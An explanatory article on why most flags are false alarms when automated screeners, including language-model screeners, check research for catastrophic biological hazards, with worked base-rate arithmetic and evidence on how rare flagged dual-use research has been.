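# Base rates and false alarms in automated screening for catastrophic research

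## What screening research for catastrophic hazards involves

Research screening means checking whether scientific work could cause serious harm, ideally before the work begins and at the latest before publication. Most organised screening concerns the life sciences, where the worry is that a laboratory could make a pathogen more dangerous and then lose control of it, or that someone else could use the results to build a weapon. Since the early 2000s, screening has relied mostly on committees and forms. Software now does part of the first sorting, and some of it uses large language models, AI systems that read and write text.

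A screener is whatever does the first sorting. It scores each item of research for hazard and flags those that score high. A flag means the item needs further review; it is not a verdict on the work or the people who proposed it.

### What passes through a screener, and when

A grant proposal is often the first document that people outside the laboratory can check for hazards. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, places the first check earlier. Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must decide, and state in writing, whether the project might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that enhances a biological agent in ways that make it more dangerous. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must also evaluate their other life-science projects, including those funded by others,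 and continue evaluating them while the work is under way.

Hazard checks are repeated because a proposal describes what scientists expect to happen, and they can be wrong. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, describe an Australian laboratory that modified mousepox virus in 2001 in the hope of making a contraceptive vaccine for wild mice. The resulting virus was more virulent than the original, and virulent even in immune mice, which nothing in the stated aim had suggested. Vennis, Schaap and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Use Quickscan*, therefore advise researchers to repeat their hazard questionnaire when a project changes or produces unexpected results, and again before publication.

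Publication is the last point at which screening can have any effect, and it is a poor one. In 2011 two laboratories submitted manuscripts showing that H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals through the air. The US government's advisory board on biosecurity first recommended publishing the general finding without the mutations that made this possible. Officials told the board that redaction would trigger export controls and that sharing the details selectively was not feasible. According to Imperiale and Casadevall, the board could then only recommend publishing in full or not at all. It recommended publishing both papers, one of them on a split vote. Preprint servers, where scientists post manuscripts before journal review, leave even less time for screening. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran their screener on papers that were already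 public.

Experiments designed and run by AI systems are a new kind of item to screen. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a collaboration in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and carried out 36,000 experiments through Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs automated laboratories for remote customers. An institutional committee of five, the minimum under the new US policy, could not read that many protocols one at a time. The policy does not cover purely computational work unless a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern takes part, but it applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the resulting agent.

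Developers of AI models also screen the questions people ask their models. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic judged that intent is hard to determine because the same capability serves good and bad ends and a sophisticated actor can hide their motive.

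### From a score to a decision

The screener usually gives each item a score, which may be a number, a count of "yes" answers, or just the presence of a word from a list. Items below a preset threshold go ahead, normally without anyone looking at them again. The screener flags items at or above the threshold for a human reviewer, who reads the plan closely, questions the researchers, and then clears the work, requires changes or stops it.

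Under the US policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, a scientist who thinks a project may qualify writes an initial risk-benefit analysis with the institution's review committee. The institution certifies the application, and the funding agency checks the scientists' written answers and looks for cases they overlooked. If the agency is seriously considering the project, the scientist and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk, and both go to a single independent national body. That body should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. Research that meets the definition cannot receive federal money, but research that only had the potential to meet it can go ahead, with changes to the experiments that keep it outside the definition and a check at least once a year. If the work later meets the definition, the scientist must halt it and report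 within 24 hours.

Under the policy, a project has "the potential" for a dangerous outcome if scientists with relevant expertise would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy expressly excludes experiments where the outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely. It gives no percentage for "non-trivial", so two experts who agree that an experiment has a one in two hundred chance of a dangerous outcome could still disagree about whether it meets the threshold.

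Under one provision, the national body may audit, at random, up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, which are the items that nobody flagged. Without such a check, reviewers see only flagged items, so they can identify false alarms but not missed hazards.

Much of this system does not exist yet because agencies first have to write their own guidance. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, is keeping a pause on projects it had already identified as potentially dangerous until its own requirements are in place, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of rule changes for its researchers.

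### What the screeners look for

Most of these systems use categories that go back to *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (often called the Fink report), which the US National Academies released in 2003 and printed in 2004. It named seven "experiments of concern": those that would make a vaccine ineffective, confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antivirals, increase a pathogen's virulence, make it more transmissible, alter its host range, help it evade diagnosis or detection, or enable its use as a weapon. The 2026 policy also has seven categories, and Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, observes that most of them were already in the Fink report. The 2026 list no longer has a separate category for weaponisation, and it adds work that makes a host population more susceptible and work that recreates an extinct or eradicated agent.

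A category alone is too broad. Vennis and colleagues ask whether an agent will become more stable outside its host, and one of the published examples they cite for this question is vaccine research, a study of a silica-coated tetanus antigen that still provokes an immune response. The US policy therefore adds a second condition, that the work must also be capable of "significant negative societal consequences". Applying that condition takes much of the judgement in the system.

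The Fink report also introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma", which gave rise to the term dual-use research of concern (DURC). DURC is legitimate life-science research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Catastrophic research is research whose results or conduct carry a serious chance of harm on the scale of a pandemic or worse. DURC is a much broader class. Vennis and colleagues give the example of yeast that turns sugar into opiates, which has an obvious criminal use but will not start a pandemic. The US policy likewise counts trade losses in a farm commodity as a significant consequence. DURC concerns only misuse, however, whereas research can also be catastrophic through an accident. Imperiale and Casadevall describe how the debate moved towards accidents in the decade after the Fink report.

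Whether a flag is an error depends on the scale of harm the screener is meant to detect. Flagging the opiate yeast is correct if the target is DURC but a false alarm if the target is catastrophic research. An accuracy figure for a screener therefore means little unless the reader knows which target its makers chose.

Imperiale and Casadevall, who had both worked on this policy from its early days, concede that experts cannot agree even on what falls under the wider class, DURC, despite having a reasonably precise definition of it, mainly because the assessment depends on judgements about risk and benefit. They note that the 2012 US policy required a risk-benefit assessment but did not say how to quantify either risk or benefit.

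### Keywords, questionnaires and language models

The oldest way to screen research is to check it against a list. The 2012 US policy covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, so the first check was whether a project used any of the listed agents or toxins. Software can do the same by matching strings of text. Sharma and colleagues began this way, searching titles and abstracts for the names of agents, technical protocols and policy terms. Matching takes little computation, gives the same answer every time and lets anyone see why an item was flagged. But it ignores meaning, so it can flag a history of anthrax outbreaks and miss a worrying experiment described without any of the listed words. Lists also go out of date. Sharma and colleagues took some of their terms from the 2024 US framework, which the July 2026 policy replaced with what its text calls a risk-based approach.

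With a questionnaire, researchers screen their own work. The Dutch Dual-Use Quickscan, a free web tool from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office, has 15 questions to be answered yes, no or unknown. Eleven are about the agent, including whether it is a high-risk pathogen and whether its virulence, transmissibility or drug resistance may increase. One is about whether others could use the resulting knowledge or technology for malicious purposes, and the last three are about what misuse could do to ecosystems, the economy and society. The threshold is very low, since a single "yes" or "unknown" is reason to talk to the institution's biorisk adviser. The adviser and researcher may then draw up a plan to reduce the risk, and cases they cannot settle go to a committee. Vennis and colleagues consider dual-use potential unlikely if all 15 answers are "no", but they don't rule it out.

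The main advantage of self-assessment is that the researcher knows the experiment better than any outsider, but the researcher also wants the experiment to happen. Imperiale and Casadevall argue that the scientists closest to such work cannot make these assessments alone. They think journal editors and institutional biosafety committees are not equipped to make them either, and propose a national board. For security reasons, the Biosecurity Office stores no answers from the Quickscan, so it cannot count how often the tool raises a concern or how often those concerns are justified.

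Language models are the newest kind of screening tool, and they can take context into account. In the second stage of their screener, Sharma and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the title and abstract of each paper and instructed it to score the paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, using a written rubric. Nine criteria concern dual-use research of concern (DURC), three concern pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and five concern how much operational detail the text reveals. The model scored each paper three times, with the categories in a different order each time, to limit the influence of earlier scores on later ones. A paper was flagged if its average score on any single criterion reached 3, so each paper had 17 chances to be flagged. The model was not given the methods sections, which usually contain the most sensitive detail.

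A score of this sort measures how closely a text fits a description of hazardous work. An operator could instead ask a model to forecast the probability that carrying out a plan would lead to a specified harm. The operator can weigh a probability of 2% directly against the harm from delay and disaster, but cannot do the same with a score of 3 out of 5 without knowing how often papers that score 3 turn out to be dangerous. Forecasts need a similar check before anyone relies on them, because a model's estimate of 2% may be wrong.

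### Hits, misses and false alarms

A screener that either flags or clears each research plan can produce four outcomes: flagging a catastrophic plan (a hit), clearing a catastrophic plan (a miss), flagging a harmless plan (a false alarm), and clearing a harmless plan (a correct clearance). "Harmless" here means only that a plan is not catastrophic. In an invented example, a screener receives 100,000 plans in a year, of which 10 are catastrophic.

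| | Catastrophic | Harmless | All plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 hits | about 1,000 false alarms | about 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 miss | about 98,990 correct clearances | about 98,991 |
| All plans | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of screened items that are truly hazardous. In the table, it is 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of hazardous items that the screener flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here about 1,000 out of 99,990, or 1%.

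Real sensitivities can be lower than 90%, even on tasks that sound easier. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a systematic review of medical studies, tested two language models on sorting abstracts into relevant and irrelevant. One found 67.5% of the relevant abstracts and the other found 80%. The reviewers concluded that neither was accurate enough to exclude studies without a human check. They could calculate these figures because people had already labelled a sample of the abstracts. There is no agreed set of labels for catastrophic research, and the numbers in the first column of the table are made up.

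Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged items that are truly hazardous. Suppose 10 of 100,000 research plans are hazardous, and a screener catches nine hazards in ten and wrongly flags one harmless plan in a hundred. It will flag about 1,009 plans, of which 9 are hazardous, so its precision is a little under 1%. Precision is this low because the base rate of hazardous plans is so low that false alarms far outnumber correct flags.

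In this example, a flagged plan is very probably harmless. The national review in the US policy may hold it up for 90 days, and the infectious disease experts in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that limiting carefully regulated research could leave countries less prepared for the next outbreak. Yet nine of the flagged plans could each contribute to a pandemic, and their flags look the same as those on the other thousand. The reviewer therefore has to decide how to handle a flag that is probably wrong but could mark one of the nine.

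## Why most flags are wrong when hazards are rare

The screener in the example is fairly good, catching 90% of catastrophic plans and wrongly flagging only 1% of harmless ones. Its precision is still under 1% because harmless plans outnumber catastrophic ones by 9,999 to 1, so it raises about 100 false alarms for every catastrophic plan it screens.

### The calculation in counts

Dividing the example's 9 hits by its roughly 1,009 flags gives a precision of 0.89%, or about one correct flag in 112.

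The total of 100,000 makes no difference to the result. Let *b* stand for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate. Out of *N* plans, *N* × *b* are catastrophic, and the screener flags a share *s* of them. The remaining *N* × (1 − *b*) are harmless, and the screener flags a share *f* of those. *N* then cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction:

precision = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

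This is a form of Bayes' theorem. The sensitivity is the probability that a catastrophic plan is flagged, but a reviewer wants the probability that a flagged plan is catastrophic. That probability equals the sensitivity times the base rate, divided by the probability of a flag across all plans.

In the example, *b* × *s* is 0.00009 and (1 − *b*) × *f* is 0.009999. The second term is 111 times the first, so it largely determines the answer. Catching all 10 catastrophic plans would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to nearly 1.8%.

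If none of the 100,000 plans were catastrophic, the same screener would still flag about 1,000, compared with about 1,009 in the example. Chance alone could move the total by 30 or so from year to year, so an operator who saw only the total could not tell a year with ten catastrophic plans from a year with none.

### The same calculation in odds

The calculation is simple enough to do mentally using odds. Before screening, the odds that a randomly chosen plan is catastrophic are 10 to 99,990, or 1 to 9,999. A catastrophic plan has a 90% chance of being flagged and a harmless plan has a 1% chance, so a flag is 90 times as likely for a catastrophic plan. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, a measure of how strong the evidence is. Multiplying the starting odds by 90 gives the odds that a flagged plan is catastrophic, which are 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111.

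The rule follows from writing Bayes' theorem once for "catastrophic" and once for "harmless", then dividing the first by the second. The overall probability of a flag appears in both and cancels, leaving the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

This form separates the quality of the test from the rarity of the condition it detects. *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016), a set of teaching slides, uses the example of a medical test with a sensitivity of 87.5% and a false-positive rate of 10%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8.75. A patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having the disease in a clinic where 1% of patients have it, and a 74% chance in a clinic where 25% do.

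The gap can be far wider for a research screener. Suppose its developers test it on papers, half of them hazardous and half harmless. In that test, 98.9% of its flags are right. If they then run the same screener on the 100,000 plans, 0.89% of its flags are right. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who saw only the first would wrongly expect almost every flag to be right.

The likelihood ratio may also change between the two settings. An operator could try to raise the base rate by screening only virology, for example, but harmless virology looks more like catastrophic research than harmless astronomy does, so the false-positive rate would probably rise too and cancel some of the gain.

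### How low the false-positive rate would have to be

For half of the flags to be right, false alarms can't outnumber hits. With 9 hits, the screener could wrongly flag only 9 of the 99,990 harmless plans, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%. That is one mistake per 11,110 harmless plans, compared with 111 for the screener in the example. The likelihood ratio would have to rise from 90 to 9,999 to cancel the starting odds.

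Even if the target were lowered to one correct flag in ten, the screener could make at most 81 false alarms, a false-positive rate of only 0.081%.

The table gives precision for other combinations, always with a sensitivity of 90%.

| Base rate | False-positive rate 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.89% | 8.3% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.89% | 8.3% | 47% |
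| 1 in 100,000 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.89% | 8.3% |

Precision depends almost entirely on the ratio of the base rate to the false-positive rate, so nearly the same numbers recur along the diagonals. When the two rates are equal, a little under half of the flags are right. When the false-positive rate is ten times the base rate, about one flag in twelve is right, and at a hundred times, about one in 112. A reader who knows that a screener has a false-positive rate of 0.1% therefore can't estimate its precision without also knowing roughly how rare the hazard is.

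### Psychological tests, computer intrusions and spies

Psychologists ran into this problem long before anyone screened research by computer. The standard statement of it is Meehl and Rosen's *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). Clinicians at the time used batteries of tests to classify patients and predict how they would fare. Meehl and Rosen argued that a clinician can often predict accurately just from knowing how common a condition is, so a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone. Most published tests could not be judged by this standard because, Meehl and Rosen complained, base rates were "virtually never reported".

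Vrieze's slides include a case in which a test fails their standard. They apply one cut-off on the F scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long personality questionnaire, at two base rates. Where 45% of people had the condition, the scale classified 82% of all people correctly, while a clinician who assumed that nobody had it would have been right about 55%. Where 16% had the condition, the scale classified 74% correctly, and the same assumption would have been right for 84%. Vrieze calls assuming that nobody has the condition "betting the base rate".

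In computer security, hazards are much rarer. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a hypothetical network of a few tens of workstations that logs a million records a day. It assumes two break-in attempts a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records are hostile. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would be real. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day alongside the two real intrusions, and only about 2% of alarms would be real.

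Axelsson concluded that a detector is limited more by its ability to avoid flagging harmless activity than by its ability to recognise attacks. He recommended comparing the number of false alarms with the expected number of real intrusions rather than with the number of harmless events. In the running example, the 1,000 false alarms are only about 1% of the 99,990 harmless plans, but they outnumber the 10 catastrophic plans by 100 to 1.

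His inputs were guesses, and he called them subjective. He then compared his target with published results for real detectors. Several had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. Some came close, including detectors that look for patterns from past attacks, but he doubted they would do as well in ordinary use. In one large US military evaluation, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors.

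Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would log more activity without a matching rise in break-ins. The same could happen in research screening if AI systems begin to propose many experiments. If the number of plans doubled to 200,000 and only 10 were still catastrophic, the same screener's precision would fall from 0.89% to 0.45%. If AI systems also proposed more catastrophic experiments, precision would fall by less, or might not fall at all.

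The best-known example with people as the items comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detectors that covers their use on employees at US nuclear weapons laboratories and similar sites. It imagines 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. If the examiners set the test to catch most spies, 8 spies fail it along with 1,598 loyal employees. Only one failed test in about 200 then belongs to a spy. If they set the test to spare loyal employees, 39 of them fail, but only 2 spies do, and the other 8 keep their jobs and their access to secrets. Precision at this stricter setting is still under 5%. (How to choose between such settings is a question for a later section.)

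Spies are ten times as common in this example as catastrophic plans are in the running one. Even so, the council thought its figures were too favorable to the polygraph, because it had assumed a more accurate test than the research supported. The 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy all tested questions about specific incidents, typically mock crimes, where a truthful answer is easier to define than for a general question about disloyalty. The council called the choice between the test's two settings unacceptable. The National Academies' news release for the study, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), opens with the advice that the federal government should not rely on polygraphs to screen employees for spies.

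### Why people expect a higher number

Axelsson introduces his argument with a medical example. A test gives the right result for 99% of people who have a disease and 99% of people who do not, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it, a result that Axelsson admits surprised him.

Psychologists call the mistake base-rate neglect, or the base-rate fallacy. People tend to ignore how common something is once they have information about the particular case, even if that information is poor. In some experiments, students estimated the grades of imaginary students. They tended to disregard useful statistics about the grade distribution when they also had a personal description, even one with little bearing on academic performance.

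Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky attributed such results to representativeness, their term for judging how likely something is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. A flagged plan to alter a virus's host range closely resembles the catastrophic research that reviewers have read about. That resemblance is evidence, and the likelihood ratio of 90 already includes it. Reviewers tend to overlook how many harmless plans look much the same.

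People also confuse a conditional probability with its reverse, for example by hearing "the screener flags 90% of catastrophic plans" as "90% of flagged plans are catastrophic". In court, this mistake is called the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose a criminal left blood of a type that 10% of people share, and a suspect from a town of 1,000 has that type. About 100 people in the town share it, so if the blood is the only evidence and the criminal lives there, the chance that the suspect is guilty is about 1%. A prosecutor might wrongly claim that it is 90%, because 90% of people don't have that blood type.

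Counts make both mistakes harder to make. The 90% is a share of 10 plans and the 1% is a share of 99,990, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, although they look it. A reader who sees only the percentages has to remember this and correct for it. The counts, 9 hits and about 1,000 false alarms, already include the base rate, so the reader can compare them directly.

### What "99% accurate" leaves out

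People use "99% accurate" in at least two ways. The doctor in Axelsson's example means that the test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. More often, it means that 99% of all results are right, which is nearly useless to know when hazards are rare.

The screener in the running example classifies 98,999 of the 100,000 plans correctly, so it is 99% accurate. A screener that never flagged anything would classify 99,990 correctly and be 99.99% accurate, but it would miss all ten catastrophic plans.

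In the polygraph example, accuracy rises as the test catches fewer spies. The test classifies about 84% of employees correctly at the setting that catches 8 spies and about 99.5% at the setting that catches 2. An examiner who passed everyone without testing them would catch no spies but classify about 99.9% correctly.

A similar problem affects claims about the items that a screener clears. In the example, 99.999% of cleared plans are harmless, but so were 99.99% of all plans before screening. Axelsson points out that when intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm will nearly always be correct, however poor the detector. The screener in the example does reduce the chance that a plan is catastrophic, from 1 in 10,000 before screening to about 1 in 99,000 for cleared plans, but this tenfold improvement is hard to see when the percentages differ only in the third decimal place.

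### Does this make screening useless?

If more than 99 flags in 100 are wrong, an operator might reasonably object to running the screener at all. Meehl and Rosen's standard seems to support the objection. The screener makes 98,999 correct classifications a year, and switching it off, so that nothing is flagged, would result in 99,990, which is 991 more.

That comparison gives a missed pandemic risk the same weight as an unnecessary review, which hardly anyone would accept. It also treats each flag as a decision about the plan, when a flag is only a reason to look more closely. For that purpose, the screener should be judged by how much it narrows the search. It cuts 100,000 files to about 1,009 and keeps nine of the ten catastrophic plans among them. Reviewers who picked files at random would have to read 90,000 to expect to find as many.

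A flag also raises the chance that a project is hazardous from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. That is still a small chance, but if the possible harm is a pandemic, it is enough to justify an hour of an expert's time. It is a much weaker reason to cancel the project. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the equivalent choice in network security: acting on every alarm is expensive because most are false, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The paper therefore proposes rules for responding to alarms.

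False alarms can also be useful. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argues that security researchers should study false positives as closely as real detections because there are so many of them. In the running example, there would be about 1,000 false positives a year. If a few hundred turned out to be routine vaccine studies, the operator would know what to fix first.

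The National Research Council used the same arithmetic and concluded that agencies should not rely on the polygraph, which is the harder challenge. Research screening differs from the polygraph example in two ways, but both differences are less reassuring than they first appear.

A failed polygraph is much weaker evidence than a flag from the screener in the example. At the setting that catches 8 spies in 10, the polygraph also fails 16% of loyal employees, so a failed test multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by only 5. The screener flags about 1% of plans, and a flag multiplies the odds by 90. But the 90 is an assumption, and real screeners could do much worse. The council worried that spies would train themselves to beat the polygraph, since they had the most to gain from it. A scientist who wanted to hide a project's purpose could likewise reword the proposal, and the screener would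 then be most likely to miss deliberate misuse.

The National Research Council observed that doctors can use an imperfect screening test when they have a more accurate one for patients who screen positive. The polygraph had no more accurate follow-up test. The council therefore advised that, if agencies used it for screening at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and should never be the basis for action against an employee.

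Experts can follow up a flag by reading the whole research plan and questioning the scientists, so the case for screening depends on how well they do this. Imperiale and Casadevall found that experts disagree even about which work counts as dual-use research of concern, and catastrophic research may be no easier to recognise. If reviewers can pick out most of the nine catastrophic plans from the thousand harmless ones flagged with them, the screener has saved an enormous amount of reading, but otherwise they have fewer plans to read and still can't tell which are catastrophic.

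The council acknowledged that polygraph screening might be useful even if it detected few spies, because people who believe in the test may confess or never apply for the job. But it warned that the same belief could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. In the running example, the screener clears one catastrophic plan, and officials who trusted the screener too much would have no reason to review it again.

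## How rare catastrophic research is, and how anyone could know

The running example assumes that 10 in every 100,000 research plans are catastrophic. That number is invented, and no one has measured the real one. If the guess is ten times too high, the screener's precision will appear almost ten times as high as it is.

The natural way to estimate the rate is to count how often reviewers have found dangerous research. The counts that journals and funders have released are low, but their accuracy depends on how reviewers defined "dangerous" and how good they were at spotting it.

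### Risk and outcome

People call research hazardous if it leads to a catastrophe or if it carries a serious chance of one. Catastrophic research, as defined earlier, only has to carry a serious chance of catastrophe.

If a research project has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic, a reviewer is right to flag it, since hardly anyone would accept that risk for one project. But if a hundred such projects went ahead, about 99 would end harmlessly, and someone looking back might count 99 false alarms even though every flag was correct.

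The same thing can happen over whole decades. Say that each of the ten catastrophic plans in the running example has an independent 1% chance of causing a pandemic, and that all ten go ahead every year. The chance of a year without a pandemic is 0.99^10, or about 90%, and the chance of ten such years in a row is about 37%. It would take about thirty years, or 300 plans, for the chance of no pandemic to fall below 5%, at which point a harmless record would cast real doubt on the 1% figure. Reviewers also limit the evidence when they stop a plan, because no one finds out what it would have done.

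Bad outcomes can also mislead. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes how military researchers read botany student Arthur Galston's 1943 thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner, and used his findings to develop Agent Orange. The US later used this defoliant in Vietnam, and it has harmed people's health ever since. Holtcamp doubts that anyone would have flagged the thesis, which contained nothing about military tactics. A reviewer who cleared it in 1943 would have made a reasonable decision despite the outcome, so it is fair to judge a screener only on what someone could have known from the plan at the time.

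The base rate also depends on how large a "serious chance" is, and there is no agreed threshold. More plans would count if the threshold were a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic than if it were 1 in 100.

### What human reviewers have found

*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) gathers counts from journals, funders and government agencies. Holtcamp reports two more counts from surveys by NIH investigators. The table shows the counts that have a known total.

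| Reviewed items | Total | What reviewers picked out | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts at the American Society for Microbiology's journals, after 2003 | 16,000 | 3 for extra biosecurity review | 1 in 5,300 | Rappert |
| Biological submissions to Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 with dual-use potential | 1 in 2,600 | Rappert |
| NIH projects using high-consequence pathogens or toxins, early 2012 | 785 | 10 as dual-use research of concern (DURC) | 1 in 79 | Rappert |
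| Yearly progress summaries sent to NIH, 2009 | 3,444 | About 100 with dual-use potential, at a first look | 1 in 34 | Holtcamp |
| Registrations with NIH's biosafety committee, 2004–2008 | 734 | About 12 as possible DURC at a first look, none after a closer one | 1 in 61, then 0 | Holtcamp |

These rows cover the wider class of dual-use work, not catastrophic research alone, and two of them record only first impressions. If the reviewers missed nothing, catastrophic research must be rarer than the table suggests.

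The microbiology journals' 3 in 16,000 is about 19 in 100,000, and Nature's 28 in 74,000 is about 38. The running example's 10 in 100,000 would fit if roughly half of the 3, or a quarter of the 28, were catastrophic, but the counts don't show how many were. The microbiology rate is also uncertain because it is based on only three referrals. The true referral rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 4 and 55 in 100,000.

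Reviewers almost never went on to block anything. Nature rejected none of its 28 for security reasons. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, report that the American Society for Microbiology's 16 journals have never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, although they have published some with an accompanying editorial. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, had picked out three proposals for extra scrutiny by the end of 2006 and judged none of them a concern on balance. Between 2009 and early 2014 it flagged two more and turned both down because the science was not good enough. Denmark's biosecurity centre told Rappert that it had not identified any DURC publications. He concluded that no formal civilian review since 2003 seemed to have found that the risks outweighed the benefits.

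There were some marginal exceptions. In *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021) mention a journal that rejected manuscripts on smallpox and anthrax out of security concerns, and describe how the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* left key gene sequences out of two papers on a new botulinum toxin. Rappert knew of the botulinum case but attributed it to the researchers, who had themselves decided to withhold the sequences until an antitoxin existed. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, editors have persuaded authors to cut or change details several times. A count of rejections alone would miss these omissions and edits.

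US federal reviewers have since turned some work down. In 2017 the US health department set up a special review for projects expected to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which scientists have made more transmissible or more virulent. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, the official record kept by ASPR, the office that coordinates these reviews, lists only four projects. The reviewers accepted two, both on bird flu, with changes. They found the enhanced-pathogen parts of the other two unacceptable as proposed. NIH funded the remaining parts of one of those projects and did not fund the other project at all.

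The figures don't allow us to calculate a rate by dividing four by the number of risky projects. NIH officials told GAO, the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress, that they support about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents and toxins on the official DURC list (*High Risk Research*, 2026). Because this is a yearly figure, a five-year project may be counted in each of its five years. The special review also covers pathogens that are not on the list.

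The count jumped in 2025, when the White House ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and NIH searched its grants for projects that might qualify. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, reports that NIH suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis, and that an NIH letter to the White House listed another 172 for possible suspension.

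The tenfold increase arose because officials were using a new definition and disagreed about who should apply it, not because the research had become more dangerous. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH says that staff at its infectious disease institute first listed every project that might fit the definition, then shortened the list to those they thought did. NIH's leadership called the shortening inappropriate and ordered them to submit the full list. An analyst would get very different base rates depending on which list they used to count dangerous projects.

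### Rare, or missed?

The simplest explanation for the low counts is that very little research is dangerous. Some of the evidence fits this well. NIH's investigators reviewed 734 registrations, looked more closely at the dozen that worried them, and decided that no one could readily use any of the work to harm the public. The microbiology journals also screen carefully. They search manuscripts for worrying keywords, check each one against a set of questions, and can send difficult cases to a committee that includes current and former members of the government's biosecurity advisory board.

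But finding nothing in 734 registrations is weak evidence about something this rare. Even if the investigators made no mistakes, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 245, which is forty times the rate in the running example.

Rappert thinks the low counts need more explaining. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US increased its spending on biodefence research by billions of dollars, much of it for the kind of work that ought to raise concern. Reviewers still found almost nothing, and people went on citing the same few experiments for a decade. He gives several reasons why reviewers may be missing hazards.

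One reason counts of catastrophic research may be too low is that many of the people who screen for it don't know what to look for. Review often begins with the scientist in charge of the project, and Rappert cites many studies in which few scientists were aware that others could misuse their work. Editors may not know what to look for either. Holtcamp describes a survey of 400 life-science journals, of which 155 replied. Only 7.7% of those had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor had never heard the term "dual-use" but had handled manuscripts that turned out to be dual-use. An editor in that position could honestly report having seen none.

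Publicity seems to affect what people notice. The Australian scientists who published the 2001 mousepox paper have argued that other groups' earlier work, and their own later work, also pointed to ways of making viruses more lethal. Hardly anyone paid attention to that work. If they are right, the famous case was one of several similar ones. This is about the most direct evidence in Rappert's article of missed hazards, though it comes from people with a reason to say that their paper was not unusual.

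Reviewers also look at one proposal or manuscript at a time, and science mostly advances in small steps. A critic who objects to a paper will hear that earlier papers had already disclosed most of its content. Rappert's example is the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, published in 2005 after a long series of funded and published studies. Anyone could have questioned that programme years earlier, but reviewers at each stage had only one more paper to assess. The counts may therefore miss a hazard that is spread over several papers.

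Even a reviewer who spots a problem will find the risk almost impossible to estimate. Rappert points out that the reviewer has to estimate the chance that an unspecified person will use the results for an unspecified weapon at an unspecified time. Most people also take the benefits of research for granted and expect anyone who alleges a risk to prove it. Under those conditions, reviewers would clear nearly everything, whether or not it was dangerous.

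Editors have had few alternatives. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that since 1985 US policy has treated fundamental research as either open or classified, with nothing in between. The paper adds that editors faced with worrying gain-of-function papers have almost always chosen to publish them in full. The number of rejections is therefore a poor measure of how many manuscripts worried someone.

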